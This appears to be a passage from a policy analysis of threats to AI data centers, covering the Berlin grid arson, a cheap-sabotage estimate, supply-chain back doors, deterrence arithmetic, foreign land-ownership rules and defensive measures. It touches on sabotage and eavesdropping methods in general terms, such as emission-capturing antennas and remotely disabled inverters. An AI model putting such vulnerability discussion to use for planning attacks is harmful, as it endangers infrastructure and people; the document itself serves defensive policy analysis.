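In Berlin, the attackers went to the power supply itself. Early on January 3, 2026, a fire damaged electricity cables on a bridge over the Teltow Canal and cut off about 45,400 households and 2,200 businesses, according to *Steglitz-Zehlendorf*, a status page from the city's grid operator, Stromnetz Berlin. The outage affected about 100,000 people and 74 care homes and was the city's longest since 1945, according to *Consequences of the Berlin blackout* (2026), an analysis by the Polish research institute OSW. Workers finished a temporary repair on January 7.

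A far-left group, Vulkangruppe, reportedly claimed responsibility (an early account is DW's *German police suspect arson behind Berlin power outage* (2026)), and RTÉ reported that federal prosecutors were investigating. Whoever set the fire had to be at the bridge, while many who lost power lived in other neighborhoods. Nothing in these accounts suggests that the attackers needed to own or rent property nearby.

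The target was the power supply to part of a city, and the accounts do not mention an AI facility. Large data centers also have backup generators that households lack, so a four-day outage might not have stopped one. The case is still relevant because it shows that a defender may need to protect a site some distance from the building that uses the power, which a buffer of controlled land around a data center would not cover.

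### Gladstone's cheap attack

Harris and Harris of Gladstone AI give a much more alarming estimate for the data center itself, that an attack costing $20,000 to $30,000 could put a $2 billion site out of action for more than six months. They combined two answers from a November 2024 visit to a data center with former special forces operators and intelligence professionals. One operator judged that a strike on a key part of such a facility "could be done" for under $20,000. The site's security lead, asked how long recovery would take, said "A year? Six months at least."

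The operator had relevant combat experience, and the security lead knew the building, so the estimate deserves some weight. But it rests on the judgment of two people, and the public version withholds the method, the part attacked and most of the reasoning about repairs. Readers can't tell how close the attacker would have to be. The operator also assumed the attacker already had the necessary components. The price therefore probably leaves out much of what makes a real operation expensive, such as studying the target and getting people and equipment into position unnoticed, which took 18 months for Spiderweb.

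The Gulf strikes support the estimate's claim about repairs, since AWS still had sites out of service after six months. They provide little evidence about the cost of an attack, because Iran attacked several sites with military drones during a war. Harris and Harris also write that simple, cheap additions to the building would block the least expensive versions of the attack. If so, an operator should make these additions no matter who owns the neighboring land, because they would also protect against someone who arrives by truck.

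### Sabotage through equipment

An adversary may also be able to disrupt a facility through equipment it made or can control from abroad. Harris and Harris warn that most transformer substations contain Chinese-made components that could serve as back doors for sabotage. A former intelligence official told them that the only guaranteed defense is to control the whole supply chain, from the mine to the installed part. No operator could do that soon, so some of this risk will probably remain for years.

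Feith gave the House intelligence committee the example of Deye, a Chinese maker of inverters (devices that convert electric current), which remotely disabled equipment abroad in 2024 during a commercial dispute. The case shows that a manufacturer can keep the power to disable equipment after selling it, but not that it could use that power to wreck a data center. Feith also mentioned that Strider, a research firm, had found more than 2,700 Chinese research papers about weaknesses in power grids. That is weaker evidence of hostile plans, since engineers everywhere study such weaknesses to fix them.

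He also pointed to an accident in Virginia. On the morning of July 22, 2026, a transmission line in the north of the state failed mechanically, and data centers across the area switched to backup power. Total demand on the grid run by PJM, which covers Virginia and a large region around it, fell from 99,984 to 96,205 megawatts, or by almost 4 percent. It was PJM's largest event of its kind, larger than two of about 1,500 megawatts each in 2024 and 2025. Voltage and frequency swung sharply, but operators brought the main imbalance within limits in nine minutes. The data centers returned to the grid within half an hour, according to *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026), a set of presentations by PJM and the local utility.

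The event was an accident, and PJM reported no significant effect on the grid's reliability. According to a commentary in Power Magazine, the switch to backup power was a success for the buildings, whose equipment worked as its owners had configured it. The accident is therefore evidence of a danger to the grid and its other users more than of a way to stop AI training. It also doesn't show that a foreign government could cause such an event on purpose, since that would take access to equipment at many sites at once, which nobody has publicly demonstrated.

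The remedies for these risks are rules about equipment and grid connections. In July, federal regulators ordered the body that writes grid reliability standards to submit its first rules for data centers and similar loads by the end of 2026. Requirements for staying connected through a disturbance should follow in 2027. Feith also described new federal restrictions on foreign inverters and other power equipment. All of these would help against a saboteur in another country, whom a land restriction can't stop.

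Remote sabotage would suit a state that wants a short outage, or an outage it can pass off as a fault. In the cases above, though, the outages that lasted for months followed physical destruction. An attacker who wants to be confident of causing an outage that long probably still needs a weapon or a person at the site.

### Why a state might wait for war

Even if sabotage can be as cheap as Gladstone's operator thought, fear of retaliation most likely keeps states from using it routinely. Governments usually answer spying with arrests, expulsions and sanctions, but a government that destroyed a $2 billion facility could expect a much harsher response, possibly a military one. An attack also alerts the victim and uses up the access that made it possible, whereas spying can keep producing intelligence for as long as it stays secret.

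A simple comparison shows how much retaliation matters. Sabotage is worthwhile for a state when

pV > c + aR

Here p is the chance that the attack succeeds, V is the value of the damage to the attacker, c is the cost of the attack, a is the chance that the victim identifies the attacker, and R is the loss from retaliation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack costs $30,000 and has a 50 percent chance of doing damage worth $2 billion to the attacker. The expected gain is $1 billion. If the victim has an 80 percent chance of identifying the attacker and would retaliate with $5 billion of harm, the expected loss is $4 billion, so the attack isn't worthwhile.

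In a war, the two countries are already doing each other as much harm as they are willing to risk, so one more attack provokes less extra retaliation. If that extra retaliation does only $500 million of harm, the expected loss falls to $400 million and the attack becomes worthwhile. The cost of the attack hardly affects either decision, and both would be the same even at $30 million, a thousand times as much. A low cost matters more to a group like the one that claimed the Berlin arson, which has little money and no country to retaliate against.

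The attacks by states fit this reasoning. Ukraine had been at war with Russia for more than three years when it attacked, Israel's commandos struck in the first hours of a war, and Iran was at war when it hit the data centers. The Revolutionary Guard claimed its attack publicly, which a state trying to avoid retaliation would not do.

But deterrence also fails in peacetime. Israel killed at least four Iranian nuclear scientists between 2010 and 2012, long before the open war of 2025, according to ProPublica. It evidently thought stopping an Iranian bomb was worth the risk and that it could tolerate Iran's response. Some national security professionals told Harris and Harris they fear China might reason similarly if an American company came close to building superintelligence, stealing what it needed and then sabotaging the company's work in a way it could deny. In the formula, V would be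 enormous and a would be small. With the invented peacetime numbers above, the attack becomes worthwhile once the attacker thinks its chance of being identified is below 20 percent.

For this reason, Harris and Harris want security good enough to make attacks attributable and the threat of retaliation credible, which is more realistic than stopping every attack. Such security also makes land a poor base for deniable sabotage, because a purchase leaves a deed, tax records and usually a trail of payments, more than a truck on a public road would leave. An owner can hide behind several companies, as the case near Whiteman Air Force Base suggests, but investigators would look at the neighbors first.

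### Land bought years ahead

If states mostly commit sabotage when war is close, the peaceful record of a foreign-owned property is very weak evidence about whether its owner would help in an attack, because even an owner with hostile plans would do nothing suspicious for years. The lack of known cases is therefore even weaker evidence about sabotage than about spying. A government worried about sabotage has to judge what a site would make possible in a crisis, and it will sometimes misjudge innocent owners.

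Sabotage is easier to prepare before a crisis, because once one begins, border checks tighten and the police look harder at rented trucks and newly formed companies. Ukraine needed a year and a half to prepare, and Israel could draw on equipment it had stored in advance. A Chinese service planning for a war over Taiwan would have similar reasons to put people and equipment in place early. Buying a site would let it stay for decades without a landlord inspecting the property, and it could use the site for surveillance even if the war never came.

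Yet most of these advantages come from having premises somewhere in the country. A site beside the target also shortens the approach, which gives defenders less time to react, and lets the attacker watch the building. But it draws more scrutiny, and the government may force a sale, as it did in Cheyenne. It also ties the attacker to one target, which may no longer be important by the time a war begins because companies keep building larger compute facilities. A warehouse near a highway could be used against many targets, and an intelligence service can rent another if the first attracts attention.

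A state preparing for a crisis could also use equipment inside facilities instead of land beside them. A manufacturer that can disable its products from abroad may have access to hundreds of sites without keeping anyone in the country. That access is less certain to last, because operators can disconnect or replace equipment they no longer trust, and disabling the equipment may not cause damage that takes months to repair. A state that wants both wide reach and lasting damage would probably prepare compromised equipment at many sites and a few stores of weapons within driving distance of the targets it values most.

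## Whether restricting land ownership stops a nearby adversary

Even if a position next to a compute facility helps a spy or saboteur, a land restriction is useful only if the adversary must hold land to get that position and officials can tell who is behind the deal.

### What an owner can do that others cannot

A spy who owns nearby land can stay for decades, refuse entry to anyone without a warrant, order a large electrical connection and put up a windowless building. The spy might need a 10-meter antenna to pick up a chip's emissions from 300 meters away, and an antenna that size would be much easier to hide for years on land the spy controls.

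A long lease gives an adversary nearly as much as ownership does. The landlord may inspect the premises or object to a mast on the roof, but a ten-year lease would outlast several generations of AI chips. In *China's Land Grab*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Burack (2024) supports land restrictions but warns that ownership is only part of the problem. A Chinese technology company could rent offices across the street from the Pentagon, or acquire an easement (a right to use someone else's land for a particular purpose) to build wind turbines near a base.

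An adversary can work from a parked vehicle for a few hours or days, which was long enough for the Russian officers in The Hague and for the trucks in Operation Spiderweb. A hired proxy, such as a citizen paid to buy a warehouse, has all the advantages of an owner and a name that won't arouse suspicion, but may talk to the police. Hacking a neighbor's computers is safest for the spy but limits them to the equipment already there, such as a laptop's Wi-Fi adapter. Ownership therefore matters most to an adversary who wants to keep bulky equipment nearby for years.

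An adversary can spy from close range without buying land. In one case from Burack's paper, China offered to donate a pagoda to the National Arboretum, which stands on one of the highest points in Washington, and planned to fit it with listening equipment shipped in diplomatic packages. The FBI stopped the project. The FBI also concluded that Chinese-made equipment on cell towers near Midwestern bases could capture and disrupt military communications, a risk that did not depend on who owned the land under the towers.

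Governments can also take away some of an owner's advantages without taking the land. Sun Guangxin, a Chinese billionaire and former army officer, bought about 140,000 acres in Texas through front companies and planned a wind farm near Laughlin Air Force Base. CFIUS approved the project in 2020, on condition that it deal with problems for the base's flight routes. Texas then passed a law that kept Sun off the state's power grid. This halted the project, but Sun kept the land.

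Ownership restrictions are harder to enforce against front companies. In 2018, a firm called Flannery Associates began buying land around Travis Air Force Base in California. It spent almost $1 billion on more than 55,000 acres, and for years local and federal officials could not find out who controlled it. In August 2023, the investors turned out to be mostly American. The alarm over the purchases was misplaced, but a foreign intelligence service could have exploited the same secrecy. Burack wants companies to disclose their real owners to national security agencies. This would make any land rule more effective and would have cleared Flannery much sooner.

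### The sites that the rules protect

CFIUS's real estate rules do not specifically protect commercial data centers, and their expansion in November 2024 did not change that. The Treasury added 40 bases to the list with a one-mile zone and 19 to the list with a longer range, according to Export Compliance Daily (2024). ArentFox Schiff notes that CFIUS can review the purchase or lease of a data center near a listed base, but such a review is meant to protect the base from a possible threat at the data center.

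The underlying law refers to ports and sensitive government property, so the Treasury probably could not list a private AI campus unless Congress changed the law. A campus may still benefit if it happens to be near a base, as Microsoft's data center in Cheyenne was, but single homes and land in urban areas are generally exempt even there (O'Melveny, 2024).

CFIUS's power to review a land purchase can depend on whether the nearby base is on its list. In 2021 the Chinese company Fufeng bought 370 acres in North Dakota for a corn mill about 12 miles from Grand Forks Air Force Base. CFIUS concluded that it could not review the purchase because Fufeng was starting a new business rather than buying an American one, and the base was not on the list. The city council voted the project down after the Air Force called it a significant threat. The government added the base to the list in 2023.

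Data centers are most likely to gain protection through the America First Investment Policy, which President Trump issued in February 2025. Dechert reports that it directs officials to consider wider powers over greenfield investments and over real estate near "sensitive facilities", a phrase broad enough to include data centers. Progress has been slow, as Feith complained.

Existing federal rules deal much more with a data center's investors, customers and equipment than with its neighbors. Morgan Lewis' *Global Data Center Projects Face Expanding US National Security Scrutiny* (2026) describes separate rules on foreign investment, personal data, chip exports and supply chains, with no single framework for data centers.

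In states that restrict land purchases near critical infrastructure, the restriction covers the land around a compute facility only if the legal definition of critical infrastructure includes data centers or something else nearby. Florida's SB 264 does not count data centers as critical infrastructure, although a data center near a power plant or an airport may still fall inside a protected zone.

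### What the farmland figures show

The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) keeps a national register of foreign-held agricultural land, including forests. Estep, Barnes and colleagues report in *Foreign Holdings of U.S. Agricultural Land Through December 31, 2024* that foreign investors had an interest in just over 46 million acres, or 3.6 percent of privately held agricultural land. China's share was 247,659 acres, according to Voidly, a data project that tallies the register. That is about 0.5 percent of the foreign-held land and 0.02 percent of all US agricultural land.

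The Chinese total appears to have fallen from a peak of 383,935 acres in 2021, according to Voidly, to 277,336 acres in 2023, according to Agri-Pulse's *Foreign land holdings increased slightly in 2023, report says*. Part of that fall may be a correction, because the GAO, Congress's auditor, found that USDA's data through 2021 counted the largest China-linked holding twice.

Other errors make the Chinese total too low. The register records only the first investor in the chain of ownership, who may be acting for someone else. A further 2.9 million acres are listed without a usable country, nearly 12 times the area listed for China. Chen Tianqiao, a Chinese billionaire and Communist Party member, bought nearly 200,000 acres of Oregon timberland in 2015, but USDA learned of the purchase only from the state's tax records and press reports. Chen's family office says another part of the federal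 government, CFIUS, had approved it.

Leases are another gap. The USDA Economic Research Service found that foreigners leased 14.1 million acres at the end of 2022, about a third of all the land they held, and owners do not have to report leases shorter than ten years. USDA asked for comments on a new reporting rule in December 2025 and received 18, according to Skadden's *Update on Reporting Requirements for Foreign Agricultural Landholders* (2026).

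Officials would learn little about spying from even a perfect register of farmland. The government considered MineOne's 12 acres a threat, though they are in a business park and are not farmland, while 200,000 acres of remote forest may pose no threat. Officials could better judge how exposed sensitive sites are from a list of everyone who owns or rents property within a mile or two of them.

### Ten thousand buyers and five spies

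An invented example shows why it matters which buyers a rule covers. Suppose 10,000 people and companies with ties to a hostile country want to buy property in one state, and five of them work for an intelligence service. One of the five would buy openly, and the other four would use front companies or local proxies. A ban on all buyers with such ties would stop the one who buys openly and bar 9,995 people and companies that have done nothing wrong.

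Now suppose the state lists its sensitive sites, and all five spies and 2 percent of the innocent buyers (about 200) want land near a listed site. When officials review a purchase, they recognize a spy 80 percent of the time and wrongly block 5 percent of innocent buyers. If everyone who buys near a site must also disclose who really owns the purchasing company, officials discover the foreign ties of two of the four hidden spies and review their purchases too.

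| Rule | Spies stopped on average, out of five | Innocent buyers blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Ban across the state | 1 | 9,995 |
| Ban near listed sites | 1 | 200 |
| Review near listed sites | 0.8 | 10 |
| Review near listed sites, with disclosure of real owners | 2.4 | 10 |

Limiting the ban to land near the sites spares 9,795 innocent buyers without letting any more spies through. Replacing the local ban with a review spares another 190, but the spy who buys openly then gets through one time in five. If each blocked purchase costs an innocent buyer $5,000, the local ban costs those 190 people $950,000 in total. The ban is worth that cost if a spy who gets through would do more than $4.75 million of harm, which is plausible next to a missile base or a large training run. This calculation leaves out the unfairness of refusing people because of where they come from.

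Disclosure helps more than the choice between a ban and a review, because most of the spies in the example don't buy land openly. If four of the five did, even the simplest local ban would stop those four.

The statewide ban looks pointless here only because every spy in the example wants to be near a listed site. The two local rules would not cover a saboteur who wants a warehouse a day's drive from the target. The statewide ban would stop that saboteur from buying openly, but renting would be an easy alternative. The example also assumes that spies who cannot buy land give up. If they rent a van or recruit a cleaner instead, the rules achieve much less, and the innocent buyers still lose their purchases.

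The example also assumes that the sites are on the list. A review that used CFIUS's current list would not stop any spies from setting up next to a compute facility unless the facility was near a listed base or a port.

### What a signal is worth

Land rules can be useful as a signal, though people who call them that usually mean it as a criticism. When the Treasury expanded its list of bases in 2024, Secretary Janet Yellen said the change would help "deter and stop foreign adversaries", according to Export Compliance Daily. A rule can deter some spying even if spies can evade it, because a spy who has to buy through a proxy pays more, depends on another person's silence, and looks guilty if someone discovers the arrangement.

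The fall in Chinese-held farmland is poor evidence that the restrictions deter buyers. Part of the fall may come from the double counting, and Chinese investment in the United States had already dropped sharply from its 2016 peak of $46 billion, as Burack notes. A better test would compare foreign purchases around the 59 bases that the Treasury added to its list in 2024, before and after the change, with purchases around bases already on the list over the same period. A drop only around the new bases would suggest that the rule deterred buyers, though not that any of them were spies.

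There is better evidence that land rules produce useful tips. Microsoft's report on the mine in Cheyenne led to a forced sale because CFIUS had the power to review the case and act on it, even without a ban. Microsoft has its own threat analysts, but USDA now has a portal where anyone can send tips about foreign-held farmland, according to Skadden. Some of those tips may be valuable, but others will probably be about people who merely have a Chinese name, and investigators will spend time on them.

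A land ban passed as a signal can also mislead the people it is meant to protect. It requires little public money, whereas shielding a building or hiring investigators is expensive. Once it passes, voters and data center operators may believe that it has dealt with nearby spies, even though most ways of getting close are still open.

### China's embassy at Royal Mint Court

British officials recently had to weigh proximity when considering China's plan to build a large embassy at Royal Mint Court, a site next to the Tower of London that China bought in 2018. The Wapping Telephone Exchange stands between two of the buildings, just outside the site's boundary, and critics feared that China could reach the data cables connected to it. The Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy raised the cables with the housing secretary, who had to decide on the plans, in *Planning application for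 the new Embassy of China, London* (2025). In a debate republished by Parallel Parliament (2026), Chris Philp, the opposition's home affairs spokesman, said that plans in The Telegraph showed a hidden chamber one meter from critical cables.

An embassy has far more privacy than an ordinary property. British officials may not enter without the consent of the head of the mission, and this protection has applied to the site since May 2018, according to *RMCRA v SSHCLG*, a High Court judgment on the project (Lieven, 2026). The protection has already frustrated one investigation. In May 2026 an embassy employee allegedly brandished a stun baton at people who had climbed a gate there. The police asked to examine the object, the embassy refused, and the police closed the case in November, according to *Diplomatic Missions in the United Kingdom* (Winterton, 2026). The police would likewise have little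 prospect of inspecting a basement at the site without the embassy's consent.

The security services nevertheless thought the risk manageable. In *China Embassy at Royal Mint Court*, Keast-Butler and McCallum (2026) gave the shared view of the British agencies they lead, GCHQ (signals intelligence) and MI5 (domestic security). They wrote that it was not realistic to eliminate every risk from a foreign embassy, and that it would be "irrational" to try when other threats matter so much. They judged that the protective measures dealt acceptably with the sensitive issues, "including cabling", and expected security advantages from replacing seven Chinese sites in London with one.

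Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee (2026), which had seen secret evidence, also concluded that the concerns "can be satisfactorily mitigated". But Philp pointed out that the committee had criticized the government's process and found that key reports lacked detail.

The housing secretary approved the embassy on January 20, 2026. The housing ministry's decision letter (MHCLG, 2026) treated general objections to China as an occupant as a matter for other parts of government, and objections about this particular site as relevant to the decision. On the cables, the minister gave significant weight to the lack of objections from any security body, and noted that the cables' owner had not raised the issue either.

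Local residents sued, and the High Court ruled against them on July 31. The court's press summary, *Royal Mint Court Residents’ Association v Secretary of State* (2026), says its task was to review whether the decision was lawful, not whether it was wise. In April, the judges had already refused to hear a separate argument about the national security measures. The residents said they would go to the Court of Appeal, according to Leigh Day's *Campaigners plan to take challenge against Chinese super-embassy to Court of Appeal* (2026). On December 1, Winterton still referred to the embassy as "proposed".

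The British government took proximity seriously. Dan Jarvis, the security minister, told Parliament that the government had made cables in the area more resilient and taken steps to protect sensitive data. It chose to protect the target and let the neighbor move in. Outsiders cannot check whether those steps are good enough, because the details are secret. Philp also accused ministers of trading security for economic ties with Beijing, which Jarvis denied.

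The decision is only a partial guide for data centers. MI5 knows where the embassy is and has a century of experience managing the risks from such buildings. A data center operator cannot watch a neighboring warehouse that closely and may not know who controls it. In this respect, a neighboring site is easier to deal with when Chinese control of it is open than when it is hidden.

### Protecting the facility itself

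Operators can take many steps of their own, and most of these work regardless of the attacker's nationality.

| Measure | Range it protects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Land restriction | Neighborhood | Proxies, vehicles and hacked neighbors |
| Stand-off distance that the operator controls | Neighborhood | Drones, long-range cameras and cables beyond the site |
| Shielding | Neighborhood and tenant | Anyone with access to the equipment |
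| Encrypted links | Neighborhood, including the whole cable route | The timing of traffic; thieves who have the keys |
| Tenant screening | Tenant | The operator's own staff; tenants with a good cover story |
| Counter-drone cover | Neighborhood, and drones from farther away | Trucks, arson and sabotage through equipment |
| Insider programs | Hands-on, and insiders working remotely | Outside hackers and listeners |

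The closest substitute for a land restriction is buying the surrounding land. Surrounding a square campus one kilometer on each side with 300 meters of empty ground would take about 1.5 square kilometers, or 366 acres. At a hypothetical price of $50,000 an acre, the land would cost about $18 million, less than 1 percent of the price of a $2 billion facility. The operator could then keep everyone off the land, including citizens, proxies and people in parked vans, whereas a land restriction keeps out only the buyers it covers.

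Buying the land works best for new sites in open country. The same land would cost about $1.1 billion at $3 million an acre, and owners in a built-up area may refuse to sell. Shielding then becomes more important. It protects the target itself, as with the cables in London, so the operator has less need to worry about who the neighbors are.

Drones are harder for a facility operator to handle alone because, in the United States, a private company generally may not jam them or shoot them down. It depends instead on the authorities and on a building that can withstand an attack. Owning a buffer of land would give guards only seconds of extra warning, since a drone flying at 20 meters per second covers 300 meters in 15 seconds.

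Insider programs cover the people an adversary has most reason to recruit once the network is secure. Feith wants AI companies to look at who has privileged access, who has undisclosed affiliations and who is behaving unusually, while protecting civil liberties. Because such a program is based on what employees do, it can catch a disloyal citizen whom a nationality rule would miss. But it can become a nationality test itself if managers start treating family in China as a warning sign.

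These measures reduce what land rules need to do. A neighbor could still watch staff and deliveries for years, or give a saboteur a closer starting point. Requiring buyers and tenants near a listed facility to disclose their real owners would address both risks with little burden on innocent people, if officials checked the answers. Such a rule would be most useful around facilities in built-up areas, where operators can't easily buy a buffer and CFIUS's real estate rules are weakest because they generally exempt urban land.
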